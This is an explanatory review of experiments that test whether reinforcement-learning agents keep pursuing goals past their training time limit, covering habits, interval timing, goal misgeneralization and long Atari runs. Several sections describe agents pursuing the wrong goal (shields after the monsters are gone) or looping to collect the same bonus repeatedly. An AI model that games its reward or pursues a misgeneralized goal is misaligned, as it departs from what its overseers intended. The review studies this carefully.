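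*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) discusses the corresponding problem for an observer. If an agent's reward is the same in every state, every policy is optimal for it, including one that looks exactly like the pursuit of a real goal, so no number of experiments can rule out a constant reward. Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose any environment needs only a few experiments to identify any other reward function, up to scale and an added constant. But this result assumes the reward function stays fixed. If a goal expires at step 200, observing the agent before then won't determine what it does afterwards.

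Lattimore and Hutter's theory doesn't cover this situation either. Their definition requires a positive weight on at least one present or future step, and an agent past its deadline has none. They break ties among the best policies with an arbitrary rule. Similarly, Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* explains that the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser speak of choosing only when differences in preference determine the act, so in their terms an agent past its deadline can only pick its actions.

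How an agent chooses among actions it values equally depends on its design. In Orseau and colleagues' model, it picks each with equal probability, so a completely indifferent agent would move at random. Other methods reward an agent for staying close to a default policy. *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (2023) describes the default as what the agent should follow when reward isn't driving its behavior. If the default gives every action the same probability, the agent would again move at random. But the default can also be learned, as in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019), where it captures behavior that is useful whatever the current goal. On a grid where every episode involved fetching coins, a learned default would probably fetch coins.

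Weak preferences can produce erratic behavior too. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) gave a planning agent a choice between 4 points at any time and 1,000 points after six steps of waiting. With a discount factor of 0.4 or less it always took the small reward, and with 0.6 or more it always waited. At 0.5 it occasionally switched between the two. Lamont and colleagues think that the two options had nearly equal value for the planner, so errors in its search determined its choice. This only resembles indifference, because the agent still had a goal, but its weak preference didn't make it stand still.

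### Habit after an outcome loses its value

To test whether an action continues once its goal has gone, psychologists train an animal to perform the action for some outcome and then make the outcome worthless. According to Schulz and Scheuber, the animal then stops if the action is goal-directed and continues if it is habitual. A deadline would similarly make coins worthless at step 200.

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a flavored drink. Some mice had two days on the final training schedule and others had seven. Before a test, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access either to the flavor it had worked for or to another one. The briefly trained mice pressed much less after free access to the flavor they had worked for than after access to the other flavor. The mice with longer training showed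 no significant difference (p = 0.63).

The evidence in people suggests the opposite. Earlier experiments had suggested that many people keep responding for food they no longer want, even after brief training. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that some of those participants still wanted the food, for instance to eat later. They therefore replaced food with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a financial loss, and trained 107 students for one or three days. Most students adjusted their behavior, and extra training made no difference. Apparent habits were more common among those who misunderstood the devaluation instructions.

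This makes overruns hard to interpret. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues could check whether a student knew that an outcome had become worthless, but an experimenter can't start by checking whether coins have become worthless to an agent past step T, because that is what the experiment is meant to find out.

We have some reason to expect strong habits in ordinary reinforcement-learning agents. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a standard account in which goal-directed control uses a model of what actions lead to, while habits come from a model-free system. PPO and Q-learning are model-free in this sense. But an agent with a clock could have learned different responses for different times, so its coin collecting may not carry over past the training time limit. Schulz and Scheuber propose testing habits in machines by training identical copies for different lengths of time, devaluing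 the outcome, and observing them without feedback. This could show roughly how often habits survive in a given kind of agent.

If an agent keeps collecting coins out of habit after its goal has expired, we can distinguish the habit from a goal when the habit stops leading to coins. A reliable habit would still count as a preference under the definition in *The Shutdown Problem*, on which an agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose it. Manusky and colleagues also ran a test in which a drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the wait. The mice with longer training pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks. An agent that still wants coins should change its route when the usual one no longer leads to them, if it can.

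### Shouldn't an indifferent agent save its effort?

One objection is that an agent with nothing to gain should at least avoid penalized actions. In the Two-Goal Gridworld, where every move loses a point, Pardo and colleagues' time-aware agent stays put when it can't reach a goal in time. If moves are still penalized once coins no longer count, an agent does better by stopping than by continuing to collect them.

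This works only if the agent still cares about penalties after it stops caring about coins, which is possible but is an extra assumption. If the deadline covers every outcome, a point lost after step 200 matters as little to the agent as a coin gained. The agent also needs a reason to avoid effort in the first place. Moves on the coin grid carry no penalty, and effort doesn't matter to a simulated robot unless its reward function penalizes it. Even people can prefer acting to resting. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that some participants in earlier experiments may have kept pressing keys out of boredom.

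Move penalties could also affect behavior through habit, though. An agent that sees a clock and loses reward for each move learns to rest at the end of many episodes, when no coin is within reach. It may also rest in the overrun, where the clock again shows little or no time left. It would then be less likely to keep collecting coins than an agent on a grid without move penalties.

### How far a test run should shift the odds

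Some simple arithmetic shows how these considerations combine. Let c be the chance that the agent's competence survives past T, and let h be the chance that habit keeps it collecting after a deadline. Suppose that c is the same for both goals and that an agent without the necessary competence never continues. Then:

- with a timeless goal, the chance of continuing is c
- with a deadline at T, the chance of continuing is c × h

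Continuing therefore favors a timeless goal by a factor of c/(ch) = 1/h. Stopping, which here includes looping, degradation and collapse, favors a deadline by a factor of (1 − ch)/(1 − c). The numbers below are illustrations.

| c | h | Continuing favors a timeless goal by | Stopping favors a deadline by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
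| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.125 |
| any value below 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an experimenter initially considers the two goals equally likely and sets h at 0.5. If the agent continues, the probability of a timeless goal rises from 50% to 67%. If it stops and c is 0.9, the probability of a deadline rises to 85%. With c at 0.2, it rises only to 53%, because an agent that was likely to fail anyway would probably stop under either goal. The last row describes the memoryless agent without a clock. A deadline could not affect its behavior, so neither result changes the probabilities.

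How an agent stops can add evidence about whether its goal has a deadline. Suppose an agent comes to a clean standstill 20% of the time if it has lost its competence, and 50% of the time if it is still competent but has neither a goal nor a habit to keep it going. If the probability that it is still competent (c) is 0.9 and the probability that habit keeps it going (h) is 0.5, a clean standstill has a probability of 2% under a timeless goal and 24.5% under a deadline, a ratio of about 12. If c is 0.2, the ratio is only 1.3. An observer who watches closely how the agent stops therefore still needs to know whether it can collect coins.

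Repeating the test on the same agent doesn't multiply these ratios. An agent with a strong habit will probably continue in all ten runs, so the experimenter will have observed the same habit ten times. Training ten agents separately would help more, although a training method that produces strong habits in one agent may well produce them in all ten.

The arithmetic also leaves out the other hypotheses. Suppose all five hypotheses start at 20%, h is 0.5, and the agent continues past T. A timeless goal, a moving lookahead, a goal that lasts until the reset, and habits in familiar states all predict this equally well, as long as the agent stays competent. The probability of a deadline falls from 20% to 11%, but the probability of a timeless goal rises only from 20% to 22%.

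## Whether an agent can tell how much time has passed

Running an agent past its training time limit can reveal a deadline in its goal only if the agent can tell how much time has passed, so an experimenter should first check whether it can.

Time-aware agents are the easiest to check, because the experimenter can read their time input and change it. Other agents may be able to track time without being designed to, either through a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, or through some feature of the world that changes during the episode.

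### Reproducing an interval

Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, adapted a task that neuroscientists had used with humans and monkeys. The agent watches a simulated screen and moves its gaze in small steps. A red cue flashes, and after an interval a yellow cue flashes. The agent must then wait for the same interval before moving its gaze to a target, and it earns a reward only if its wait is close enough. The interval was a random multiple of 10 frames, from 10 to 100 frames (about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds).

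One agent had an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent network. It learned to reproduce the intervals almost perfectly, and it succeeded with intervals it hadn't trained on, including some outside the training range. It had apparently learned a general rule rather than ten separate durations.

To see how the agent kept time, Deverett and colleagues reduced the activity of the LSTM's 128 units to the single combination that varied most. This number rose steadily between the two cues and then fell, reaching its starting level when the agent had waited long enough, so the network was in effect counting up and back down.

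The LSTM didn't need any training for this. In one variant, Deverett and colleagues left its random starting weights unchanged and trained only the rest of the agent, and the agent learned the task just as well. The activity of a random recurrent network apparently changes enough over time for other layers to learn to use it as a clock.

### Clocks outside the agent

Deverett and colleagues also trained a feedforward agent, which had no memory and could respond only to the current image. Surprisingly, it learned the task too, although more slowly. Its waits varied more, were biased towards the middle of the range, and were less accurate for intervals it had not been trained on.

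The agent kept time by moving its gaze along a fixed path across the screen after the red cue. When the yellow cue flashed, it left that path and followed another one to the target. After a longer interval, its gaze had gone further along the first path, and it then took a longer route to the target. The position of its gaze, visible in the current image, showed how much time had passed. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after "stigmergy", which means coordination through traces in the environment. They mention a study of rats that solved a timing task similarly, by filling the interval with a fixed routine of movements.

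Even a memoryless policy could act on a deadline if its own movements indicated how much time had passed. An experimenter who checked the agent's inputs for a clock could miss one that the agent creates by moving. The coin collector is unlikely to create such a clock, because its path depends on where new coins appear and any detour would reduce the number of coins it collects.

Some features of the world change with time whatever the agent does. Suppose the coin grid had a fuel gauge that started at 500 and dropped by 1 on every step. It would read 300 at the end of every training episode, so it would work as well as a step count. A counter for collected coins would be a rougher clock, because a skilled agent takes its 30th coin around step 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 20 steps. The distance a robot has walked works similarly if the robot walks steadily.

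Agents can also use traces they leave behind. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents without internal memory to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid whose squares looked alike except for faint noise. When the shortest path to the goal was visible, an agent with 16 adjustable weights per action did better than one with 64 and no visible path. In another experiment, the agent's own movements left a trail that gradually faded. The trail let a smaller agent match a larger one without it, although the effect was statistically significant at only one of the five sizes. The agents earned reward only for reaching the goal, not for using the trail. They used it to navigate, but its fading also shows roughly how long ago the agent passed, so an agent could use a similar trail to estimate elapsed time.

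### Marking every fourth frame

In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at clocks inside recurrent networks. They used PPO to train an LSTM agent to watch a video one frame at a time and mark every fourth frame. The agent gained 1 point for each correct mark and lost 1 point for each wrong or missed mark. An episode lasted 20 frames, so the best possible score was 5.

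The agent learned the task, and the activity in its LSTM rose and fell in a cycle of four steps. The swings were especially large in the units that most influenced the decision to mark a frame. Agents trained to mark every second, third or fifth frame developed cycles of matching lengths.

Once the agent had learned the task, its clock didn't depend on the video. The agent still scored 5.00 on a blank video and 4.35 on a random sequence of frames. But new agents trained only on blank, constant or random frames failed to learn, so the agent seems to have needed a coherent, changing video to develop its clock. An agent might therefore still be able to track time during an overrun even if the experimenter has removed every external clue.

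A four-step cycle wouldn't be enough to track a deadline at step 200, because the network would be at the same point in its cycle at step 200 as at steps 4, 8 and 12. To act on the deadline, an agent would need something more like the counter that Deverett and colleagues found, and it would have to run for the whole episode.

The clock would also have to start at the right time. In another version of the video task, a red frame appeared partway through the episode, and only the marks after it counted. Strong oscillations with the right period appeared only after that frame. Finding a clock in a network therefore doesn't show that the clock measures time since the reset. Even if it does, recurrent memory can drift in a long run.

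### Waiting for soup

*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent can earn reward without keeping time, unlike in the video task. The agent moves around a small kitchen, puts an onion in an oven, waits for soup to cook, and takes it to a delivery counter for a reward of 1. Trying to take the soup too early has no effect and no penalty. The agent can't see the oven's timer, and the oven doesn't show when the soup is ready.

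The simplest solution is to try the oven on every step until the soup comes out. This works for any cooking time and doesn't require a clock. An agent with a clock could instead wait until the soup should be ready. To tell these strategies apart, Pednekar and colleagues recorded the first oven check, which is the time on the oven's timer at the start of the unbroken series of attempts that ended with the agent taking the soup.

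They compared three architectures: a convolutional neural network (CNN) without memory, an LSTM, and a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), which more closely resembles biological neurons. They trained separate agents for cooking times from 4 to 24 steps. The table shows the average first check for three of these times.

| Agent | 6-step cooking time | 12-step cooking time | 24-step cooking time |
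|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 256 units | 5.90 | 11.96 | 23.73 |
| LSTM, 125 units | 5.62 | 11.46 | 22.75 |
| CTRNN, 256 units | 4.56 | 8.83 | 16.92 |
| CTRNN, 125 units | 3.71 | 7.14 | 18.92 |
| CNN, no memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

The CNN usually started checking the soup at once. The LSTMs waited until it was almost ready, although waiting earned them nothing extra. The CTRNNs also waited longer when the soup took longer to cook, but they started checking too early.

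An agent could time its wait by repeating a fixed routine, such as stepping up and down, as Deverett and colleagues' feedforward agent did with its gaze. To check for this, Pednekar and colleagues counted how many different sequences of actions each agent used while it waited. The larger recurrent agents used many, which suggests that they kept time internally.

These clocks weren't exact. For the 24-step cooking time, the timing of the 125-unit LSTM's first check had a standard deviation of 2.7 steps across training runs and starting positions. If the spread grew in proportion to the interval, it would be about 24 steps at step 200, and agents with a deadline there would mostly stop between steps 150 and 250. Their average score would decline gradually, which researchers might mistake for degradation. The spread for a single trained agent could be smaller, and nobody knows whether it grows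 proportionally over intervals this long.

In a harder version of the task, the agent had to learn several cooking times, each with its own signal on the oven. It could take the soup at any time but earned the full reward only within the right window. Pednekar and colleagues added a new cooking time each time the agent mastered the earlier ones. With five cooking times, 83% of CTRNN runs reached the required score within the training budget, compared with 42% of LSTM runs. When the agent had to take the soup on the exact step, 63% of LSTM runs got past a single cooking time, but no CTRNN run did.

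Agents needed much more training to adapt to the fifth cooking time than to the fourth. Among the runs that succeeded, the median number of training steps was 20 times as high for the CTRNNs and 33 times as high for the LSTMs. Learning to time one interval evidently doesn't make every new one easy to learn, so an agent that can time an oven for 24 steps may not be able to time a 200-step episode.

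Agents could more easily judge whether an interval was short or long. In another task, the oven signalled when the soup was ready, and the agent had to choose one of two delivery counters depending on how long the cooking had taken. Among runs that learned to deliver soup, all of those using the 125-unit LSTM sorted the intervals successfully, compared with 8.3% of those using the CNN. The successful agents also handled durations they hadn't trained on, including some up to four steps longer than the long training interval, which they generally treated as long. An agent that behaves differently early and late in an episode might similarly treat the start of an overrun as "late" and keep behaving as it did just before step T.

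### When the food doesn't arrive

Psychologists have long run a similar test on animals, called the peak-interval procedure. A light or tone comes on, and the animal earns food for its first response after a fixed interval, such as a rat's first lever press after 30 seconds. On occasional probe trials, the signal stays on but no food comes. According to *Temporal scaling and computing time in neural circuits*, researchers have used the procedure with mice, rats, goldfish and humans.

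*Isolating the delay component of impulsive choice in adolescent rats* describes a version in which probe trials are the same as ordinary ones except that the reward mechanism is off and the trial runs far past the usual reward time. The rat therefore has no sign at the start that food won't come. In *Recalibrating timing behavior via expected covariance between temporal cues*, probe trials lasted three to four times as long as the longest interval the rats had trained on, and they ended regardless of what the rats did.

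*A multilayer drift‐diffusion broadcast model* (Balcı, 2026) describes the typical result. On a single probe trial, the animal does little at first, starts responding rapidly before the usual reward time, and stops after it. The average over many trials is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at about the usual reward time. The pattern stretches as the delay gets longer. Animals that expect food after 10 seconds start responding at about 5 seconds, and when the delay increases to 24 seconds, they may start at about 12.

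The peak in pressing shows that the rat has learned when to expect food. When pressing falls after the peak, the rat is as hungry as before, because it hasn't eaten during the trial, and it starts pressing again on later trials. So the fall doesn't show that food stops mattering to the rat after a deadline, though it can look that way. Balcı's explanation is that the animal stops anticipating the reward, like someone who realizes that a traffic light stuck on red must be broken but still wants to cross the junction.

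Devaluation tests, by contrast, directly reduce an animal's desire for food. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, eight rats pressed a lever for food less often after a 30-minute break in which they could eat, but a break without food made no significant difference. Hunger and timing can therefore affect responding in different ways, and peak-interval studies measure the two separately. *The Role of the Serotonergic System in Time Perception* lists both the maximum response rate and the time of the peak among the standard measures.

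An agent that stops collecting coins after step 200 could be like the rat on a probe trial. It may still have the goal of getting coins but have learned to expect none at that point. However, the rat's training gives it much better reasons to change its behavior at a particular time. The rat has received food at the usual time and, after a few probe trials, has also experienced long waits without any. The agent has received no special reward at step 200 and has no experience of what follows.

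### Having a clock and using it

An agent may track how much time has passed without this affecting its choices. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained recurrent agents on a memory task that didn't require timing. The agent saw one of two stimuli, waited, then had to choose the other one. Some units in the network were still most active at particular moments during the wait, and the activity of others steadily rose or fell. In untrained networks, almost every unit met the standard criterion for a "time cell", a neuron whose activity marks a particular moment.

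Lin and colleagues also trained agents to judge which of two stimuli lasted longer. A simple linear formula could recover the elapsed time from the network's activity equally well whether the agent answered correctly or not, so the network contained accurate information about time even when the agent's judgment was wrong.

Information about elapsed time may not be in the part of the network that chooses actions. When Lin and colleagues gave the policy and the value estimate separate networks, the units that peaked once or ramped during the wait were mostly in the value network, while the policy network's activity oscillated. A frozen policy with its own network doesn't need the value estimate to choose actions, so timing information in the value network wouldn't affect what the agent did after the training time limit.

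A network may also track something that only correlates with time. In a version of the memory task where the agent could move around during the wait, the network's activity still looked like a record of time. But when Lin and colleagues separated the effects of time, place and stimulus on that activity, only place had a significant effect. An experimenter who found a similar pattern in a walking robot might think it was tracking time when it was tracking its position.

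An agent therefore needs a clock to have an implicit deadline, but its treatment of coins must also depend on that clock. The timing experiments encouraged agents to learn this kind of dependence. Deverett and colleagues' agents lost reward if they responded at the wrong time. In the soup task, checking early had no penalty, but taking the soup worked only after a certain delay.

Most agents trained with a time limit T have never been rewarded for predicting when T will arrive. The coin collector gains nothing from knowing when step 200 is coming, unlike the Hopper agent that dived at the end. A skilled agent may also rarely reach the limit. Episodes in the soup task ended after 200 steps if the agent hadn't delivered the soup, but a good agent would finish long before then, and Pednekar and colleagues measured how well agents time the oven, not the episode.

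A recurrent coin collector could still have an implicit deadline if training happened to connect its coin collecting to a signal that changes with time. But nothing in its reward favors that connection, so a tester who starts with even odds between a timeless goal and a deadline at step 200 is probably overestimating the chance of a deadline.

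## Continued pursuit and looping past the limit

An agent that has no deadline and keeps its skills should carry on after step T. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects cases of agents that stay skilled in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. One of these cases, a small game called Monster Gridworld, is the closest thing to a direct test. Only the length of the run differed between training and testing.

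### Shields after the monsters are gone

The game starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters on a 14-by-14 grid. Each apple is worth 1 point. The monsters chase the agent and are slightly faster, because each has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn. The agent loses a point if it runs into a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the shield and the monster both disappear. Shields are worth no points, and the agent can carry at most ten. The best policy is to go for shields while any monsters remain and for apples once they are gone.

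Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps. For each length they trained ten agents from different random seeds, for at least three billion steps each. They dropped the best and the worst and ran the other eight for 100 test episodes. Every test episode lasted 200 steps, so the 25-step agents ran 175 steps past their training limit and the 100-step agents ran 100 steps past theirs. The 200-step agents had no overrun and served as the comparison.

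The 25-step agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents. Their training episodes had almost always ended with monsters still on the grid, so they had learned in conditions where shields matter most. In the longer test they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. The 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, both took shields only about as often as an agent that moves at random.

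The 25-step agents did adjust somewhat. Shah and colleagues place the agents' behavior between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". That describes an average over eight agents, so it could mean that every agent switched partially or that some switched fully and others hardly at all. The project's website, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, has videos of a 25-step agent that doesn't switch completely to apples, but it labels them as cherry-picked.

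The experimenters also built the game to produce this result. In a comment on a forum post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, one of them recalled that they had wanted shields to matter in short episodes and apples in longer ones, and had to "play around" to achieve this. The experiment shows that a short time limit can have this effect, but not how often it does.

### Whether the agents could tell the time

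The agents saw an image of the whole grid and the number of shields they were carrying. Neither input showed the elapsed time directly, though the number of monsters left roughly indicated it. The agents probably also had memory. Shah and colleagues used the same training set-up as for another game, CoinRun, whose network contained an LSTM with 256 units, and the only change to the network they mention is a simpler image encoder. So, unlike the memoryless coin collector, these agents could in principle have acted on a deadline.

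The 25-step agents even had a slight reason to track time, because a shield picked up on step 25 can't block anything before the episode ends, while an apple picked up then is still worth a point. If training counted no reward after step 25, the best policy would switch to apples in the last few steps. An agent that had learned this switch and still treated the episode as nearly over after step 25 would have collected many apples past the limit, but the 25-step agents collected too few. This suggests that a sense of time had little influence on their choices, although they could easily have failed to learn a switch worth only a fraction of a point per episode.

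### What else changed after step 25

Shah and colleagues describe the test as a distribution shift, meaning a change in the situations a model encounters, caused solely by running the agent longer. The longer run matters because the agents changed the grid during it. By the middle of a test, the step count had passed 25 and the monsters were gone. An agent placed on a grid without monsters at step 1 would face the same choice between shields and apples. If it also went for the shields, the number of steps would not be needed to explain the behavior.

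The result is therefore mainly evidence about what the agents were pursuing. Training hadn't forced them to distinguish "get shields" from "get shields while there are monsters", and running them past the time limit revealed the difference. A more ordinary possibility is that the agents want only apples, but stock up on shields because they expect more monsters. Such agents would have no reason to pick up an eleventh shield, so counting the shields agents took when they already had ten would help separate the two explanations.

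The 25-step agents kept pursuing something competently for up to 175 steps after the point where every training episode had ended. This is their only evidence about how long their goals last. It counts somewhat against a goal with a deadline at step 25, but a habit of fetching shields could have persisted past such a deadline and produced the same behavior.

The 100-step agents are the better test of whether goals extend past the training limit, because their training had included grids without monsters. In steps 101 to 200 they faced familiar situations and did about as well as agents trained on those steps. They showed no sign of a deadline at step 100. But habits work best in familiar situations, so this is only weak evidence for a goal with no time limit.

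This kind of failure can also happen without a time limit, as it does in Tree Gridworld, another of the paper's environments. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. The environment has no episodes or resets, and the agent never stops learning. As the agent became better at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees in most copies of the environment and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. Here too, the agent's own success changed its surroundings, and a goal that had worked until then began to fail.

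A recent benchmark, *Tape* (2026), makes a more conventional comparison using agents that work on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Seven types of agent trained with a horizon of 32 steps did slightly worse with a horizon of 64. PPO's success rate, for instance, fell from 7.0% to 6.7% under familiar rules and from 4.2% to 3.6% under new ones. *Tape* attributes the drop to strategies that depend on the horizon. But no agent succeeded more than about 8% of the time even at the original length, so the small drop reveals little about the agents' goals.

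### Atari games without a time cap

Much longer runs come from research on Atari video games, where researchers usually stop a game after 5 or 30 minutes. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) argued for removing this cap. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, and agents that reach the cap get nearly the same score. Human players also needed several hours to set their records.

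They trained Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, and their own variant, Rainbow-IQN, on 61 games. The table shows how the scores changed with playing time on the 58 games that have a human world record. A score of 0% matches random play and 100% matches the record.

| Agent | Measure | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | Median score | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% |
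| Rainbow | Mean score | 14.86% | 17.09% | 24.54% |
| Rainbow | Games above the record | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN | Median score | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% |
| Rainbow-IQN | Mean score | 17.62% | 20.18% | 30.89% |
| Rainbow-IQN | Games above the record | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The median hardly changes, so extra time did little for either agent on a typical game. The mean rises because of a few games that never ended. Rainbow-IQN was still gaining points after 100 hours of Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids. Toromanoff and colleagues counted each endless game as 200% of the record, so these three games account for about 10 of the 31 percentage points in Rainbow-IQN's uncapped mean.

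On Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN reached endless play in all five training runs and Rainbow in none. Both agents trained on the same game under the same time rules, so a difference in skill explains this result better than a difference in goal scope. Skill was also the better explanation for the agents that pushed cubes to targets.

Toromanoff and colleagues also trained the agents without a cap, or in practice with a cap of 100 hours, so these results aren't strictly overruns of a training time limit. Endless play on Asteroids can't show that a goal persisted past a deadline, because training set no deadline at 5 or 30 minutes. The results are useful because they show what can happen in a very long run, including several things that would be easy to misread in an overrun.

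### Frozen games and a score that starts again

Some long runs went wrong because of the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. The game froze in BattleZone and, less often, in Yars' Revenge. Even more than 20 hours of random actions produced no reward and didn't end the game. On a graph of reward over time, an agent in a frozen game looks like one that has stopped trying. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore ended any game that went five minutes without a reward.

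Other interruptions are part of the game. In Breakout and many other games, the player has to press a particular button to start, and often to continue after losing a life. An agent that hasn't learned this can stand idle for a long time. In Tennis, agents often learn not to serve, because early in training they lose more points in rallies than they win. Such an agent does nothing from the first minute, which is one reason to compare behavior after the limit with behavior before it.

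The score can mislead even when the agent plays well. The counter in Asterix resets to zero at one million points, and the emulator then gives the agent a reward of minus one million. In an early version of their experiments, Toromanoff and colleagues saw Rainbow's scores climb to a million and then fall to apparently random values between zero and a million. The agent was playing almost perfectly and passing the million mark many times before it died, although the scores looked like a collapse. An agent that earned 2,050,000 points would have a recorded score of 50,000 and rank below one that earned 900,000.

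They found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender. It is easy to detect because no genuine reward in the 61 games is below −1,000. It could be harder to recognize in an overrun, because if a counter rolled over soon after the training time limit, the agent's recorded score would drop sharply around the time an experimenter was checking whether the agent's goal had a deadline.

### Circling for the same bonus

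In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level. The agent discovered this early and spent the rest of training collecting the same bonus repeatedly. Toromanoff and colleagues saw very similar behavior in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The rule that ends an episode after five minutes without a reward doesn't stop this kind of loop, because the agent is rewarded each time it repeats it.

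The main reason others have given for capping episode length is that agents can get stuck in loops. In *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, Fan (2021) calls unlimited episodes unreasonable because an agent can loop forever in games like Kangaroo, and recommends a 30-minute cap, which also favors agents that score quickly. A cap is sensible for ranking algorithms, since an endless loop wastes computing time and its score depends only on when someone stops the game. But a cap also removes evidence about an agent's goals, because after 30 minutes an agent on a small loop may look like one that is working its way through the game, and the difference may become clear only if both continue.

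The Bank Heist agent gets more points on every lap. Training rewarded points, so its looping is continued pursuit of the training reward, even though a person who wants to finish the game would say it is making no progress. The hopping robot also repeated the same movements for a million steps, and each repetition took it further forward.

Discounting can make an agent prefer such a loop even when better rewards exist elsewhere. If leaving the loop means 100 steps without reward and the discount factor is 0.99, the rest of the game must be worth at least 2.7 times as much as the loop to justify leaving. Training in these experiments also clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so a large prize counted no more than a small bonus. An agent that loops for these reasons has a goal with a limited lookahead. But an agent may equally loop because it never found out what the next level contains,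 which is how Toromanoff and colleagues explain the looping in Kangaroo.

### Loops without reward

An agent can also repeat itself and gain nothing. Suppose the coin collector has no memory and always makes the same move in the same situation. Until it takes the coin, only its own position changes, and there are 99 squares it could be on. If it makes 99 moves without reaching the coin, it must have visited some square twice, and from then on it will repeat the same route.

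In training, the reset at step 200 would end such a loop. Suppose the agent's policy has a flaw that traps it on one coin in 1,000. With about 30 coins in an episode, the flaw would spoil roughly 3% of training episodes, and the trainer might never notice. In a run long enough for 3,000 coins, or about 20,000 steps, the agent would have about a 95% chance of getting trapped, even though its goal had not changed.

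The risk of looping is the same for every coin, so across many runs the loops would begin at widely scattered times, including some before step 200. With a deadline at step 200, changes in behavior would cluster around that step. An experimenter has to look at individual runs, not only their average, to see the difference.

Toromanoff and colleagues added randomness to the game. On each step, there was a 25% chance that the game would repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This would eventually disrupt a loop that depended on repeating an exact sequence of moves, but the Bank Heist agent kept circling. Its policy must have been steering it back to the bonus after each disturbance.

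Loops can also come from state aliasing. Suppose the coin collector can see only the squares next to it, and its policy is to go up when it sees nothing and down when it sees a wall above. On the top row it moves down, which puts the wall out of view, so it moves up again. It will bounce between the top two rows until a coin comes into view, which will never happen if the only coin is at the bottom of the grid. Memory would let the agent notice that it had just been at the wall. If the whole grid is visible, the agent already has all the information it needs, so a loop is the fault of its policy.

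Both kinds of loop are competence failures, because an agent pursuing coins would collect more by leaving the loop. Language-model agents can also repeat themselves, though their repetition can have additional causes specific to text generation.

### Pacing before a puzzle

Some loops are useful. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a recurrent agent that often walked in a circle, without touching any boxes, before it started on a level.

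Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that circling gave the agent more time to compute. Its network runs a fixed number of calculations per step and carries the results over to the next, so more steps allow a better plan. Each step incurs a 0.1-point penalty, and the only rewards are 1 point for each box placed on a target and 10 for finishing the level. Leaving aside discounting and the smaller rewards, a six-step circle loses 0.6 points, so it raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than 6 percentage points.

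The researchers recorded 13,702 cycles on levels of medium difficulty, and most began within the first five steps. They then let the network run for six steps at the start of each level without carrying out its moves. These "thinking steps" eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, when the agent was about to enter a cycle, they replaced the cycle with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more.

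The network's activity supports the explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that reads information out of a network, to predict where the agent would push each box. The predicted plan was less accurate at the start of a cycle (a score of 51%) than at comparable moments in other episodes (68%). The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them.

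They also retrained the agent with an extra action, doing nothing, and varied its penalty from 0.05 to 0.1 points. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in a circle, while the total number of steps in cycles, including those spent standing still, stayed about the same. Some of the original cycles were probably accidents, since thinking steps didn't remove them all. A network without memory couldn't use extra steps to think, because it restarts its calculations on every step.

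A memoryless agent that walks in circles is therefore not using those steps to plan, but a recurrent agent might be. If an overrun takes a recurrent agent into an unfamiliar position, it could pause for a few steps to plan before continuing. An experimenter who stopped the run during that pause would record looping, although a slightly longer run would have shown continued pursuit.

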